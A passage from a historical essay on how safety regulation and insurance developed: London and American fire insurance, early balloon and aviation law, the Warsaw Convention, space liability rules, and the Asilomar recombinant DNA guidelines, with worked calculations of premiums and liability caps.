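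Insurance took much longer. Benjamin DeLaune proposed a scheme to the Corporation, the City of London's governing body, in 1669, and Augustus Newbold, one of its deputies, proposed another in 1674. The committee responsible never found time for Newbold's plan, and he submitted a revised version in 1679. If Londoners were like the American flood victims Gallagher studied, the Great Fire would have had little effect on their demand for insurance by then, though a fire that destroyed about 500 houses in Southwark in 1676 may have renewed their fear of fire.

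In May 1680 a news-sheet reported that private investors were opening an insurance office. Barbon was the leading investor, and the plan closely resembled Newbold's. The Corporation did not start preparing Newbold's scheme in earnest until November 1680. Barbon's office, at first called the Insurance Office and later the Fire Office, sold its first policy in September 1681, and the Corporation was ready two months later. In the pamphlet war that followed, Barbon's side accused the Corporation of copying the idea and gambling with public land. The Corporation stopped selling policies in 1682.

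Barbon also had a fund to pay claims before premiums came in, which the earlier projectors may have lacked. He was a property developer and collected ground rents, which house owners pay to the owner of the land. He and his partners placed rents worth £2,106 a year in a trust as security for customers. A court had ruled in 1673 that a trustee's creditors could not seize trust assets. Clow thinks this arrangement mattered because Barbon was a notorious debtor whom few people would otherwise have trusted.

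Historians disagree on the starting date. Scott says Barbon ran an office from 1667, a year after the fire, which would make the disaster a much more direct cause. Clow calls this earlier office spurious. The earliest known policy, from October 1681, is only number 111, which supports Clow. The news-sheet of 1680 also called the office new.

The Great Fire probably did more for insurance by changing London than by frightening people. Barbon made a great deal of money from the rebuilding. Brick houses were safer to insure, and the building rules gave insurers a simple distinction on which to base prices. The fire also set landlords against tenants, who were supposed to keep paying rent on houses that had burned down. A special court sat from 1667 to 1672 to decide who should pay for rebuilding, and Barbon addressed his first prospectus to both landlords and tenants.

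Without the fire, London would probably have had its first fire insurance office later, or from a different founder. But the idea was at least thirty years older than the fire, and Hamburg had put a similar one into practice before it suffered any catastrophe on London's scale. In Kingdon's terms, Barbon was a policy entrepreneur who took up a proposal that had existed for years.

### What a policy cost

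The Fire Office insured houses but not their contents. Its premiums depended on the value of the house, the length of the policy and the building material. Timber houses cost twice as much to insure as brick ones. In 1698, according to the London Museum's *Printed Ephemera*, a year's cover for a brick house cost six shillings.

Many early customers bought cover for much longer. The Insurance Museum's *The father of fire insurance* describes policy number 1403, which would pay £130 if a house near the Barbican burned down within 31 years. The owner paid £5 19s 2d (£5.958 in decimal pounds) at the start.

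Dividing by 31 gives less than four shillings a year, but that is too low, because the office had all the money at the start and could invest it. Suppose it earned 6 percent, the legal maximum for lenders at the time. The equal yearly payment *a* that would be worth the same satisfies

5.958 = *a* × (1 − 1.06<sup>−31</sup>) / 0.06 = 13.93*a*

so *a* is £0.428, or about 8s 7d. That is 0.33 percent of £130. Ignoring expenses and partial damage, the office would break even if one house in 300 burned down each year.

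The Corporation charged even less, offering to insure a brick house for ever at £4 per £100 of value. At 6 percent interest, £4 earns 4s 10d a year, which would cover the losses if about one house in 420 burned down each year.

Barbon's office may have charged too little. By 1684 it had sold 4,000 policies for £18,000 and, by its own account, paid out more than £7,000. Much of the money had to last for decades, but if claims had continued at the pace of the first three years, the remaining £11,000 would have run out in less than five. If sales were steady, about 2,000 policies were in force on average, so claims came to about £1 3s a year for each house, nearly three times what the Barbican owner was in effect paying. These figures are rough and come from one of Barbon's own pamphlets, where a large total of claims paid was a selling point. They suggest that the office depended on new customers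 and on its ground rents, which came to slightly less each year than its average claims.

Its first lasting competitor, the Friendly Society, was founded in 1683 as a mutual, in which policyholders covered one another's losses. Members paid less at first and owed a further sum after each serious fire. In 1694 it asked for about five shillings per £100 after fires in Eastcheap and the Strand, and another two after one in Lombard Street. The owner of a £130 house would have owed a little over nine shillings for those fires, slightly more than the yearly cost of the Barbican policy. The mutual did not have to set the right price in advance, but its members could not know what they would owe in a bad year.

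Each firm then asked the king to stop the other from trading. In December 1687 James II's Privy Council decided that the Friendly Society's method was better for the public. Six weeks later, the Council gave the Fire Office a monopoly for a year, after which the two firms were to take turns selling policies, three months at a time. Scott doubts that the patents were ever issued, and both firms carried on. By 1690 about one London house in ten was insured.

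### Firemen and careless owners

Newbold's plan had included men with engines and buckets, and Barbon's office put the idea into practice. It hired Thames boatmen, gave them uniforms and tools, and fixed a metal badge to each insured house so they could recognise it. Tom Scott's *Did Insurance Fire Brigades let uninsured buildings burn?* gives evidence that the companies told their men to help at every fire, contrary to the popular story that they let uninsured houses burn. Insurers had good reason to do this, because a fire in an uninsured house could spread to an insured one next door. Their customers therefore paid for protection that their neighbours received free.

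The London offices did less about moral hazard. Charging double for timber houses rewarded people for owning brick ones but not for being careful with candles, and the offices could not charge careless customers more if they had paid for 31 years in advance.

Hamburg's fund was stricter. Owners bore a quarter of any loss themselves and had to spend the rest on rebuilding. The city also fined anyone whose house caught fire. People responded by hiding fires, so the city soon dropped the fine for those who raised the alarm and punished those who kept quiet. According to an 1843 report, Hamburg's firemen earned more the longer a fire lasted, and so had an interest in not putting it out too quickly.

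In Hamburg, demand also grew without a new disaster, because lenders accepted a building as security only if the owner had insured it. When the city made insurance compulsory in 1817, the number of policies hardly rose, because nearly every owner already had one. Compulsion worked less well elsewhere. *The Earliest Fire Insurance Company in Berlin and Brandenburg, 1705–1711* (1958) describes how Prussia's rulers tried to force their subjects to protect themselves through a scheme that lasted six years.

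### American insurers and the great city fires

The first American fire insurer, a mutual in Charleston, opened in 1735 and closed after a large fire in 1741. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin organised a more durable one, the Philadelphia Contributionship. The historian Baranoff describes the early American mutuals as offshoots of volunteer fire brigades, so their members already helped one another with ordinary fires. The Contributionship surveyed houses before insuring them. In 1781 it stopped covering houses with trees in front because the trees got in firemen's way. Owners who wanted to keep their trees founded a rival mutual in 1784.

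Most early American insurers sold policies in a single city. In 1835 a fire destroyed New York's business district and bankrupted 23 of the city's 26 fire insurers. Companies concluded that they had to spread their risks over many places, and did so by appointing local agents. The change took about twenty years, roughly as long as London had taken to get its first fire insurance offices. By 1860 national companies had replaced local ones as the core of the industry.

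As insurers spread out, they faced more competition, which pushed prices down to a level that covered ordinary fires but not the destruction of a city. Insurers knew the danger, and in 1866, 75 companies formed the National Board of Fire Underwriters to set uniform rates. Members undercut one another, however, and gave up the attempt in 1870. Chicago burned in 1871 and Boston in 1872.

| Fire | Insured losses | Insurers that failed | Share of claims paid |
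|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 1871 | $90–100 million | 68 of about 200 | About 40% |
| Boston, 1872 | Over $50 million | 32 more | About 70% |
| Baltimore, 1904 | $55 million | A few, all in Maryland | 90% |
| San Francisco, 1906 | About two-thirds of $350 million | 20 suspended business, some temporarily | About 90% |

The Chicago and Boston fires revived the National Board's plan, but only temporarily. By 1875 the Board had organised more than 1,000 local boards to enforce its rates, but the system collapsed again during the depression that followed the financial panic of 1873. In 1877 the Board let local agents set the rates. By the mid-1880s these agents were running local cartels across the country, although there had been no other fire on Chicago's scale.

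Two disasters had failed to stop insurers from undercutting one another. Baranoff attributes the eventual end of this practice to a change in the market, the growth of large commercial buildings. Twenty or more companies might each insure a small part of one building, so an agent who undercut the others risked losing a share of their future business.

Baranoff credits the higher, steadier prices for the fact that fewer insurers failed after Baltimore's fire than after Boston's, since the two fires cost insurers about the same. Some of the credit must go to the industry's growth, because by 1904 it covered about $20 billion of property, and a $55 million loss was a much smaller share of the total than it would have been in 1872. Customers disliked the cartels, and by 1906 nineteen states had passed laws against them. After the Baltimore and San Francisco fires, states began to accept joint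 rates and review them instead. The disasters led states to legalise an arrangement that insurers had already been using for twenty years.

### What insurers could learn from frequent fires

Ordinary fires happen often enough for an insurer to learn from them. If one house in 300 burns each year, an office with 4,000 houses can expect about 13 fires a year. If the fires are independent, that number will typically vary by about 3.7, or 27 percent. Over ten years, the office would expect 133 fires with a typical variation of about 9 percent, so it would know its costs fairly well.

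According to Baranoff, a fire that destroys a city comes once or twice in a generation, so thirty years of records would contain one or two examples. Insurers in the 1860s therefore had good figures for most of their losses but almost none for the fires that would ruin them.

Even frequent losses did not always lead insurers to set better prices. Eighteenth-century sugar refiners boiled sugar over open fires, and their buildings often burned. The Insurance Museum reports that one London insurer, the Hand in Hand, paid nearly £5,000 for only four refinery fires between 1721 and 1738. Three competitors stopped insuring sugar refineries from the late 1730s, but the Hand in Hand kept its rates low and paid for another 22 fires between 1751 and 1800.

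The American cartels used experience more systematically. Their inspectors charted the buildings in a city, and some cartels charged owners more for defects such as missing fire doors. In 1911 New York began requiring insurers to report premiums and losses in a uniform way. Because nearly every large company did business there, the rule in effect covered the whole country, and in 1914 the National Board set up an office to gather the figures. Fire insurers had a proper national loss history only about 160 years after Franklin's mutual.

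Critics doubted that any of this made cities safer. The Richmond Fed quotes the zoologist Maynard Metcalf, who complained in 1916 that private fire insurance "has removed the individual motive for fire prevention". His complaint was fair for owners who could insure a whole building at a flat rate, but less so for those whose premiums fell when they fitted fire doors.

### Testing electrical goods and grading cities

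Electric lighting became a new cause of fire in the 1880s. Insurers already covered the buildings where people were installing it, so they did not have to create a market first. By 1882 fire insurers in New York had written rules for wiring. In 1893 Chicago's insurers had William Merrill, a young electrical inspector from Boston, check the wiring at the World's Fair, and in 1894 they paid for him to open a small testing laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories. Manufacturers submitted wires, switches and lamps, and Merrill's staff tried to make them fail. Insurers could then charge more for buildings with equipment that had not passed. A national code for wiring followed in 1897.

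Electricity was still new, and even in 1907 only about 8 percent of American homes had it. But faulty wiring had already caused many fires, so the laboratory is an example of learning from routine losses rather than pure foresight. The cartels probably made it possible, because an association could divide the cost of testing among insurers, whereas a single insurer that paid to test a lamp would have helped all its competitors.

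The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes insurers' investment in standards to a crisis of profitability, and reports that the San Francisco fire wiped out all underwriting profit since 1860. That fire cannot explain a laboratory that opened twelve years earlier, but the losses in Chicago and Boston may have helped persuade insurers that prevention was worth paying for.

The insurers' work on building codes followed disasters more closely. In 1905, a year after the Baltimore fire, the National Board published a model code for cities to adopt. Its engineers were also inspecting cities, and that October they reported that, by all underwriting experience, San Francisco should already have burned down. Six months later an earthquake broke the city's water mains, and fires destroyed more than 500 blocks. From 1916 the Board graded cities on their water supply, fire department and building laws,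 and insurers used the grades to set rates, so a city could lower its residents' premiums by buying better fire engines.

Building codes got their own grade much later. When Hurricane Andrew struck southern Florida in 1992, the area had one of the strictest codes in the country, but many builders had ignored it and inspectors had approved their work. In 1995 the Insurance Services Office, which grew out of the old fire-rating bureaus, began grading communities from 1 to 10 on how well they enforced their codes.

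## Who asked for early rules: aviation and space launch

American aircraft makers in the 1920s asked for regulation, unlike the Florida builders who ignored their building code before Hurricane Andrew. They wanted federal inspectors and pilots' licences, and Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, said theirs was the only industry that favoured being regulated by the government. Rules for flying often came early, in one case before flying had killed anyone, but the people who pressed for them were not always the people at risk.

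### Balloons over Paris

The Montgolfier brothers launched a hot-air balloon in public in June 1783, and that November two men flew one across Paris. *An Historical Survey of International Air Law before the Second World War*, by Sand, de Sousa Freitas and Pratt, traces the first air law to 23 April 1784, when Lenoir, the lieutenant of police in Paris, forbade balloon flights without a special permit. No balloonist had died by then. Ypres adopted a similar rule the same year, followed by Namur in 1785 and Hamburg in 1786.

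Historians disagree about why the police restricted balloons. Johnson (1980), in *Aviation Insurance*, thinks they wanted to protect landowners whose property the crowds trampled. EHNE's *Origins of the Aerostat (1780s)* stresses the danger of the flights themselves, especially those with hydrogen. Béving, in *De la « Charlière » au ballon-sonde*, mentions the risk of fire. Towns that could not afford a manned flight sent up small hot-air balloons and let them drift, and these could set fire to whatever they landed on. An ordinance of 1784, Simonnin's *Ordonnance de police qui fait défense de fabriquer*, forbade people even to make balloons. The police probably banned the small ones that carried a flame and required permits for the rest.

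Two accidents in 1785 showed that the fears were sound. In May a balloon started a fire that burned about a hundred houses in Tullamore, Ireland, and in June Jean-François Pilâtre de Rozier, one of the two men who had first crossed Paris by balloon, died with a companion while trying to cross the Channel. The police could see the danger without a theory of flight or a balloon disaster because everyone in an eighteenth-century city knew from ordinary fires what a burning object could do to a roof.

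The Paris police prefect issued the city's next rule in 1819, requiring balloons to carry parachutes and banning flying experiments during the harvest. This rule probably did follow a death, that of the famous performer Sophie Blanchard, who fell to the street that July after fireworks set fire to her balloon above a Paris pleasure garden.

Kissimmee, Florida, went further than Paris by regulating aircraft before it had any. Air & Space Magazine's *The First U.S. Air Law Was In a Town Without Airplanes* describes how the town of 2,000 people passed an ordinance in 1908, after its attorney had seen machines flying close to buildings in Paris. Aircraft within 20 feet of a pavement were limited to eight miles an hour, and the council was to buy an aeroplane so that the marshal could enforce the limit. Some residents thought the ordinance was a joke. The first aeroplane came to the town in 1911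 and killed a cow on take-off.

### Insurers try aeroplanes

The first person to die in an aeroplane crash was Thomas Selfridge, an American army officer flying with Orville Wright in September 1908. Insurance followed within about three years, though sources disagree on the date. Insurance Journal (2011) reports that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, dates its first aviation policy to 1911, while Bogardus (2005) puts it in 1912. Johnson cites authorities for 1908, 1910, 1911 and 1912.

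Lloyd's standard policy of 1911, known as White Wings, paid only for harm to other people and their property, because underwriters thought the aircraft themselves were too likely to crash. Pilots often had to land in farmers' fields, where sightseers did further damage. Underwriters had already covered an air race at Belmont Park, New York, in October 1910, for £100,000 at a premium of £500. At that price they would break even, before expenses, if one race in 200 led to a total loss. Air racing was about a year old, so the premium can only have been a guess.

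According to the usual account, underwriters at Lloyd's stopped insuring aircraft in 1912 after bad weather at an air meeting caused several crashes. They returned after the First World War, cut their premiums to win business and lost heavily in the early 1920s. For several years most London underwriters would not insure aircraft.

A former pilot, Captain Lamplough, helped to persuade a group of insurers to try again. The British Aviation Insurance Group opened in August 1924, according to *From Biplanes to Drones*, a history of Global Aerospace, which is descended from the group. In the United States, Reed Chambers and David Beebe organised an insurance pool after failing to find an American insurer for an airline, Florida Airways. The pool opened in July 1928 and paid $1,606.37 on its first claim, which came four months later when a monoplane ran into fog on the way from Montreal to New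 Jersey.

Crash cover was expensive. A table of American rates in an actuaries' paper, also called *Aviation Insurance*, lists 12 to 12.5 percent of the price of a new plane for a private owner, even with a pilot who had flown more than 500 hours, and 18 percent for a flying school. The owner also bore the first 10 percent of any loss. Those rates imply that underwriters expected to pay for something like one private plane in eight. Cover for passengers and freight became much cheaper. Papers Past's *Aviation Insurance* (1935), a New Zealand newspaper report, says that the British group had cut premiums as it gained experience, until many of these rates were lower by air than by land or sea.

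Insurers entered early, failed, and built a lasting market only after they had a record of losses. The losses that drove them out and those they later used to set prices were routine, so they did not wait for a catastrophe.

### Law before airlines

Governments worried about foreign aircraft crossing their borders. *The Paris Convention of 1910*, by ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, traces the diplomacy to 1870, when Bismarck told the French that he would treat balloonists flying over German-occupied territory as if they had crossed his lines. In 1908 at least ten German balloons came down in France carrying more than 25 people, most of them army officers. France invited the European powers to a conference in 1910, where 19 states drafted 55 articles on matters such as registration and the rules of the road. They did not sign the draft, mainly because they disagreed about whether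 a state had to treat foreign aircraft like its own.

The Paris Convention, signed on 13 October 1919, reused much of that draft. Under it, each state controlled the air above its territory, aircraft needed certificates of airworthiness, crews needed licences, and a permanent commission kept the technical rules up to date. The first regular international air service, between Paris and Brussels, was then less than seven months old. Crashes had killed hundreds of aviators before the war and far more during it, but governments negotiated because they needed to settle who could fly over whose territory, a question that the huge growth of aviation during the war had made urgent. Sand and colleagues credit lawyers with solving many of the legal problems of flight before aircraft were advanced enough to cause them.

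The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, and for years almost anyone there could fly almost any aircraft. Former army pilots toured the country in cheap surplus planes, selling rides and sometimes killing their passengers. In July 1919 a burning airship fell through the roof of a Chicago bank, and 13 people died. Manufacturers complained that such accidents frightened off customers, investors and insurers, and that states were starting to pass conflicting laws. Bills for federal regulation repeatedly failed in Congress.

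Then in September 1925 a storm tore apart the navy airship *Shenandoah* over Ohio, killing 14 men. Colonel Billy Mitchell publicly accused the military's leaders of criminal negligence, and President Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow to look into aviation. The board endorsed a civil aviation bureau, and in May 1926 Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act, under which the Commerce Department licensed pilots, inspected aircraft, lit the airways and investigated accidents. The sequence fits Kingdon's account, since the industry had its proposal ready and a military disaster led to its adoption. The Act came before any major airliner crash in America, but hardly before losses.

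### The Warsaw bargain

An airline that flew over three countries could face three different laws on what it owed a dead passenger's family. In 1923 the French government introduced a bill on airline liability, concluded that only a treaty would work, and called a conference for 1925. A committee of legal experts worked on the text for the next few years, and 33 states met in Warsaw in October 1929 to finish it.

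Under the ordinary law of many countries, a dead passenger's family had to prove that the airline had been negligent, which is hard when the crash has destroyed the evidence and killed the witnesses. The Warsaw Convention instead made the airline pay unless it could prove that it had taken all necessary measures to avoid the accident, or that it could not have taken them. In exchange, the airline's liability was limited to 125,000 francs per passenger, except in cases of wilful misconduct or if it had issued no ticket.

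The franc in the treaty was a fixed weight of gold, 65.5 milligrams, nine-tenths pure. The cap was therefore

125,000 × 0.0655 × 0.9 = 7,369 grams of gold

or about 237 troy ounces. At the 1929 price of $20.67 an ounce that came to $4,900. In 1934 President Roosevelt raised the official price to $35, and the cap became the $8,300 that American lawyers always quote.

A full-time American worker earned about $1,100 a year in 1934, so $8,300 equaled seven or eight years of wages. By 1965 it equaled about 14 months of the typical family's income.

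Whether a family gained depended on what it had lost. Let D be the family's loss, q its chance of proving negligence under ordinary law, and r the chance that the airline fails to prove its own care. Ordinary law is worth qD to the family, and Warsaw is worth 8,300r if the loss exceeds the cap. With q at 0.3 and r at 0.9, which are only illustrative, Warsaw is better as long as

D < (0.9 × 8,300) / 0.3 = $24,900

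A clerk's widow would probably have benefited from the capped-liability rules, but families of high earners and survivors with terrible injuries did not. The singer Jane Froman needed dozens of operations after the Pan American flying boat she was on crashed at Lisbon in 1943, and the courts limited her compensation to the cap.

There is a good case for calling the Warsaw treaty an act of foresight. Drafting began when few airliners carried more than about twenty people, so no single crash could have prompted it. The treaty settled who had to prove what before there were large claims to dispute, and by about 1960 more than fifty states had ratified it. Johnson adds that its liability cap helped bring insurers back to aviation, but this can be only partly true, because the British group and the American pool both opened before the delegates met in Warsaw.

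There is also a good case for calling the cap a subsidy. Around 1929 airlines killed about 45 passengers for every 100 million passenger-miles, so on a 200-mile flight, roughly London to Paris, a passenger's chance of dying was about 1 in 11,000. An airline that paid the $4,900 cap for every death would have needed 44 cents a passenger. If families' real losses averaged $25,000, full compensation would have cost $2.25 a passenger. The passengers' families in effect covered the difference. Many of the negotiating governments already subsidised their airlines or owned part of them, so they had an interest in a low cap. The cap had no fund behind it comparable to the government guarantee that backed the insurance under Price-Anderson.

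No one consulted American passengers about the Warsaw Convention either. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Elisa Chan, et al., Petitioners v. Korean Air Lines, Ltd* (1987), a brief to the Supreme Court, the Senate approved the treaty in 1934 by voice vote, without hearings, a report or debate.

The cap's later history makes the subsidy reading more persuasive for those years than for 1929. Countries agreed to double the cap in 1955, but the United States thought the increase too small and stayed out. In November 1965 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the convention. Just before the deadline, the airlines agreed to a limit of $75,000, nine times the old one, on flights to, from or through the United States. They also accepted liability up to that sum regardless of fault, as Levine explains. If they could afford this within six months of the threat,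 they could presumably have afforded much of it sooner.

Kennelly (1975) complained in *Aviation Law* that a family might recover far more than $75,000 for a death on a domestic flight, while the new limit allowed no more than that for the same death if the passenger's ticket ended in London. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, killing all 269 people aboard. The airline had printed its notice of the limit in eight-point type instead of the ten-point type it had promised. The families argued that it had therefore lost the protection of the cap, and the US government supported them, but the Supreme Court ruled for the airline in 1989. A jury later lifted the cap by finding wilful misconduct.

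Governments gave up the bargain in the Montreal Convention of 1999. Airlines now pay damages up to a threshold, originally about $135,000, whoever was at fault. Above it, they owe full damages unless they can show that they were not negligent. They must also carry insurance. A treaty signed at Rome in 1933 would have required insurance for damage on the ground, but only six states ratified it. The United States now requires airlines to carry $300,000 of passenger cover per seat for three-quarters of their seats, according to *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum. For a plane with 180 seats, that is $40.5 million.

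### What crashes taught

Today's passenger safety rules have a different history from the liability rules. The 1926 Act made the Commerce Department responsible for both the radio beacons that guided aircraft and the investigation of crashes, including those in which a beacon might have failed. In March 1931 the wooden wing of a Fokker airliner broke over Kansas, killing the football coach Knute Rockne and seven others, and the department temporarily grounded airliners of that type. In May 1935 an airliner short of fuel in fog crashed in Missouri, killing Senator Bronson Cutting. The department blamed the airline, which blamed the department's radio.

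Cutting's Senate colleagues took up the dispute in an investigation led by Royal Copeland, whose drug bill was stalled at the same time. The Civil Aeronautics Act of June 1938, which Roosevelt signed two days before the drug law, moved regulation to a new agency and gave accident investigation to a separate board. Cutting's death was a major reason for that board. But airlines wanted the Act because it gave existing companies secure rights to their routes and made it hard for new ones to compete.

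The next reform owed less to airline lobbying. In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, in airspace where pilots were expected to see and avoid one another without controllers keeping them apart. All 128 people aboard died. Congress funded radar, and in 1957 a presidential adviser proposed a single agency for all air traffic. In the spring of 1958 military jets hit two more airliners, and about 60 people died. A senator introduced a bill the day after the second of these collisions, and the Federal Aviation Act became law that August. It created an agency that could direct military as well as civilian traffic, which the armed forces had long resisted.

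Most lessons from crashes came through investigation, without legislation. Two British Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up over the Mediterranean in early 1954, killing 56 people in all. Engineers put the fuselage of another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to imitate flights. The cabin split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. The two lost aircraft had made roughly 1,300 and 900. Repeated pressure changes had cracked the metal near openings in the cabin far sooner than the designers expected. Manufacturers everywhere could read the findings, and they changed how they built and tested cabins.

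International rules adopted in 1951 require the country where an aircraft crashes to investigate. Other countries with an interest, such as the one that built the aircraft, may take part. The investigation is meant to prevent another accident, and the courts decide blame. In the United States, the investigating body has been fully independent of the regulator since 1975. It publishes a probable cause and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them.

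The death rate in air travel fell from 45 per 100 million passenger-miles around 1929 to below one by 1965. The chance of dying on a commercial flight anywhere in the world fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, an improvement of nearly 8 percent a year. Jet engines, radar and better weather forecasts account for part of this, and nobody can say exactly how much is due to regulators. But many of the improvements reached every airline quickly because investigators had worked out the causes of earlier crashes.

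Even this system does not always act on near misses. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners near that airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other more than 15,000 times in a little over three years. The authorities closed the helicopter route only after the collision.

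### Satellites and falling debris

Space insurance began with the first commercial communications satellite, Intelsat I, or Early Bird, in April 1965. Data Center Dynamics' *Paying the premium* recounts that Lloyd's underwriters covered it against physical damage before launch and that no claim was made. The buyer was protecting its own property, and the underwriters took a modest risk on the ground before they took the larger risk of insuring the flight. Rockets had been failing in public since the 1950s, so the underwriters had some idea of what could go wrong. The market was nearly twenty years old when it had its first really bad year, 1984, in which several satellites failed, including an Intelsat worth $100 million.

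The law on harm to other people also came early. The Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects opened for signature in March 1972, adding detail to a principle of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. A state that launches an object must pay for any damage it does on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if no one was at fault. For damage in space, the victim must prove fault. Unlike the Warsaw Convention, it sets no limit on compensation.

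Countries without rockets pressed hardest for protection, because debris was already falling to Earth. In 1960 pieces of an American rocket landed in Cuba and reportedly killed a cow. In 1962 a piece of a Soviet spacecraft hit a street in Manitowoc, Wisconsin, and in 1964 an American satellite burned up over the Indian Ocean with a plutonium power source aboard. None of these incidents killed anyone, but they gave delegates real examples of the danger.

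Six years after the signing, in January 1978, the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 came down in northern Canada and scattered radioactive pieces of its reactor over a large area. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search, claimed C$6 million, and accepted C$3 million in 1981. The settlement did not mention the convention, and the Soviet Union did not admit liability under it. Having a convention in place before the accident gave Canada something to bargain with, but it recovered only about a fifth of its costs.

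The American scheme for launch companies arose from a different kind of disaster than the one it covers. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the government stopped using shuttles to launch ordinary commercial satellites. The makers of older rockets saw a chance to take over that business, but they feared a ruinous claim if a rocket fell on a town. Their European rival Arianespace had a government guarantee against such claims, and in 1988 Congress gave the American companies one as well.

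The scheme has three layers. The Federal Aviation Administration estimates the maximum probable loss of each launch, set so that the chance of greater harm to the public is below 1 in 10 million. The company must insure itself up to that figure or $500 million, whichever is less. The government may then pay a further $1.5 billion in 1988 money, roughly $4 billion now, if Congress votes the funds. The company is liable for anything above that. If a rocket insured for $500 million did $6 billion of damage, the company would still owe about $1.5 billion after the government paid its share, enough to bankrupt most launch firms. Under the original Price-Anderson Act, a nuclear operator would have owed nothing beyond its insurance.

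### Requests from the industry and from the ground

| Step | Who pressed for it | Harm before it |
|---|---|---|
| Paris balloon permits, 1784 | City police | No deaths |
| Paris Convention, 1919 | Governments, with France in the lead | Many pilots, few passengers |
| US Air Commerce Act, 1926 | Aircraft makers and airlines | Many pilots, a Chicago bank, a navy airship |
| Warsaw Convention, 1929 | Governments with young airlines | Crashes that killed a dozen or so at a time |
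| US Acts of 1938 and 1958 | Congress, and airlines in 1938 | Airliner crashes at home |
| Space Liability Convention, 1972 | Mostly countries without rockets | Debris, but no deaths |
| US launch indemnity, 1988 | Rocket makers | No deaths among the public |

The idea that basic law comes early because the industry wants it fits the American laws of 1926 and 1988. It also fits the Warsaw Convention if governments count as speaking for their airlines. In these cases the industry got law it could show to a bank or an insurer. But the police in 1784, the French government in 1910 and the countries without rockets asked for rules on behalf of people on the ground, who gained nothing from the flights. They also acted early, perhaps because they had no investment that rules could harm.

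Early law mostly settled who could fly, who was liable and for how much. Lawyers could answer those questions by analogy with ships, railways and fires, but nobody could predict the fatigue life of a pressurised cabin that way. The 1919 convention required a certificate of airworthiness, but inspectors' checks were based on experience with earlier aircraft, and both Comets that broke up in 1954 had valid certificates.

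## Whether scientific warnings are enough: genetic engineering, space and the ozone layer

In 1975 a group of biologists tried to write safety rules for a kind of accident that had never happened, which the aircraft inspectors of 1919 could not do. The biologists had raised the alarm about their own experiments. No insurer had asked for the rules, and no company needed them to reassure its bank. Other scientists gave early warnings about microbes on spacecraft and about the ozone layer. In all three cases people accepted limits before anyone could name a victim, which is hard to reconcile with the view that safety rules only follow losses.

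### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals, to bacterial DNA. The obvious next step was to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, and one of the teachers, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object. Berg was annoyed and argued back, but he consulted colleagues and put the experiment on hold. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg could not say for certain that the laboratory's staff would be safe.

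Berg's method was so difficult that few people could have copied it. Then in June 1973, at a conference on nucleic acids, Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to join DNA from any two organisms. Baltimore (2022), who later helped to organise the Asilomar meeting, recalls that scientists at the conference began to imagine genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or cancer spreading on plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. They voted overwhelmingly to write to the National Academy of Sciences, and by a smaller majority to publish the letter. *Science* printed it that September.

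The Academy turned to Berg, who formed a committee. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biology, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

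As far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed the pause, including those whose scientists thought it was foolish. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the last comparable attempt was in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use. The biologists asked for less than the physicists had, keeping the list of banned experiments short partly so that others would accept it. The pause lasted only seven months before the meeting.

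### Matching the precautions to the risk

About 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, together with some lawyers and 16 journalists. Berg and the other organisers doubted that the scientists would agree on anything, and at first planned no vote. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what could happen to scientists and their institutions if an experiment hurt someone. Berg later remembered some of the audience turning pale. The next day the participants approved the organisers' draft, with no more than five or six votes against any part of it.

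The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* put most experiments into four classes, with stricter containment for those that seemed more dangerous.

| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes a spray | Most DNA from cold-blooded animals |
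| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, bacteria that grow poorly outside a laboratory | DNA from mammals or from tumour viruses |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated waste and air, bacteria rigorously tested for weakness | Some work on dangerous disease organisms |

The rules prohibited some experiments for the time being, including copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make something harmful. The organisers expected to relax the rules as knowledge improved.

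NIH issued its own guidelines on 23 June 1976 and described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations (NIH 1976). They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, much like those in the table, and three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3, for the bacteria themselves. EK1 was an ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli* that seldom settles in the human gut. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the strain until only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, they also had to feed the bacteria to animals to confirm this.

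EK2 sounds stricter than it was. A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so if someone poured a litre down the drain, the number of survivors would be about

10¹² × 10⁻⁸ = 10,000

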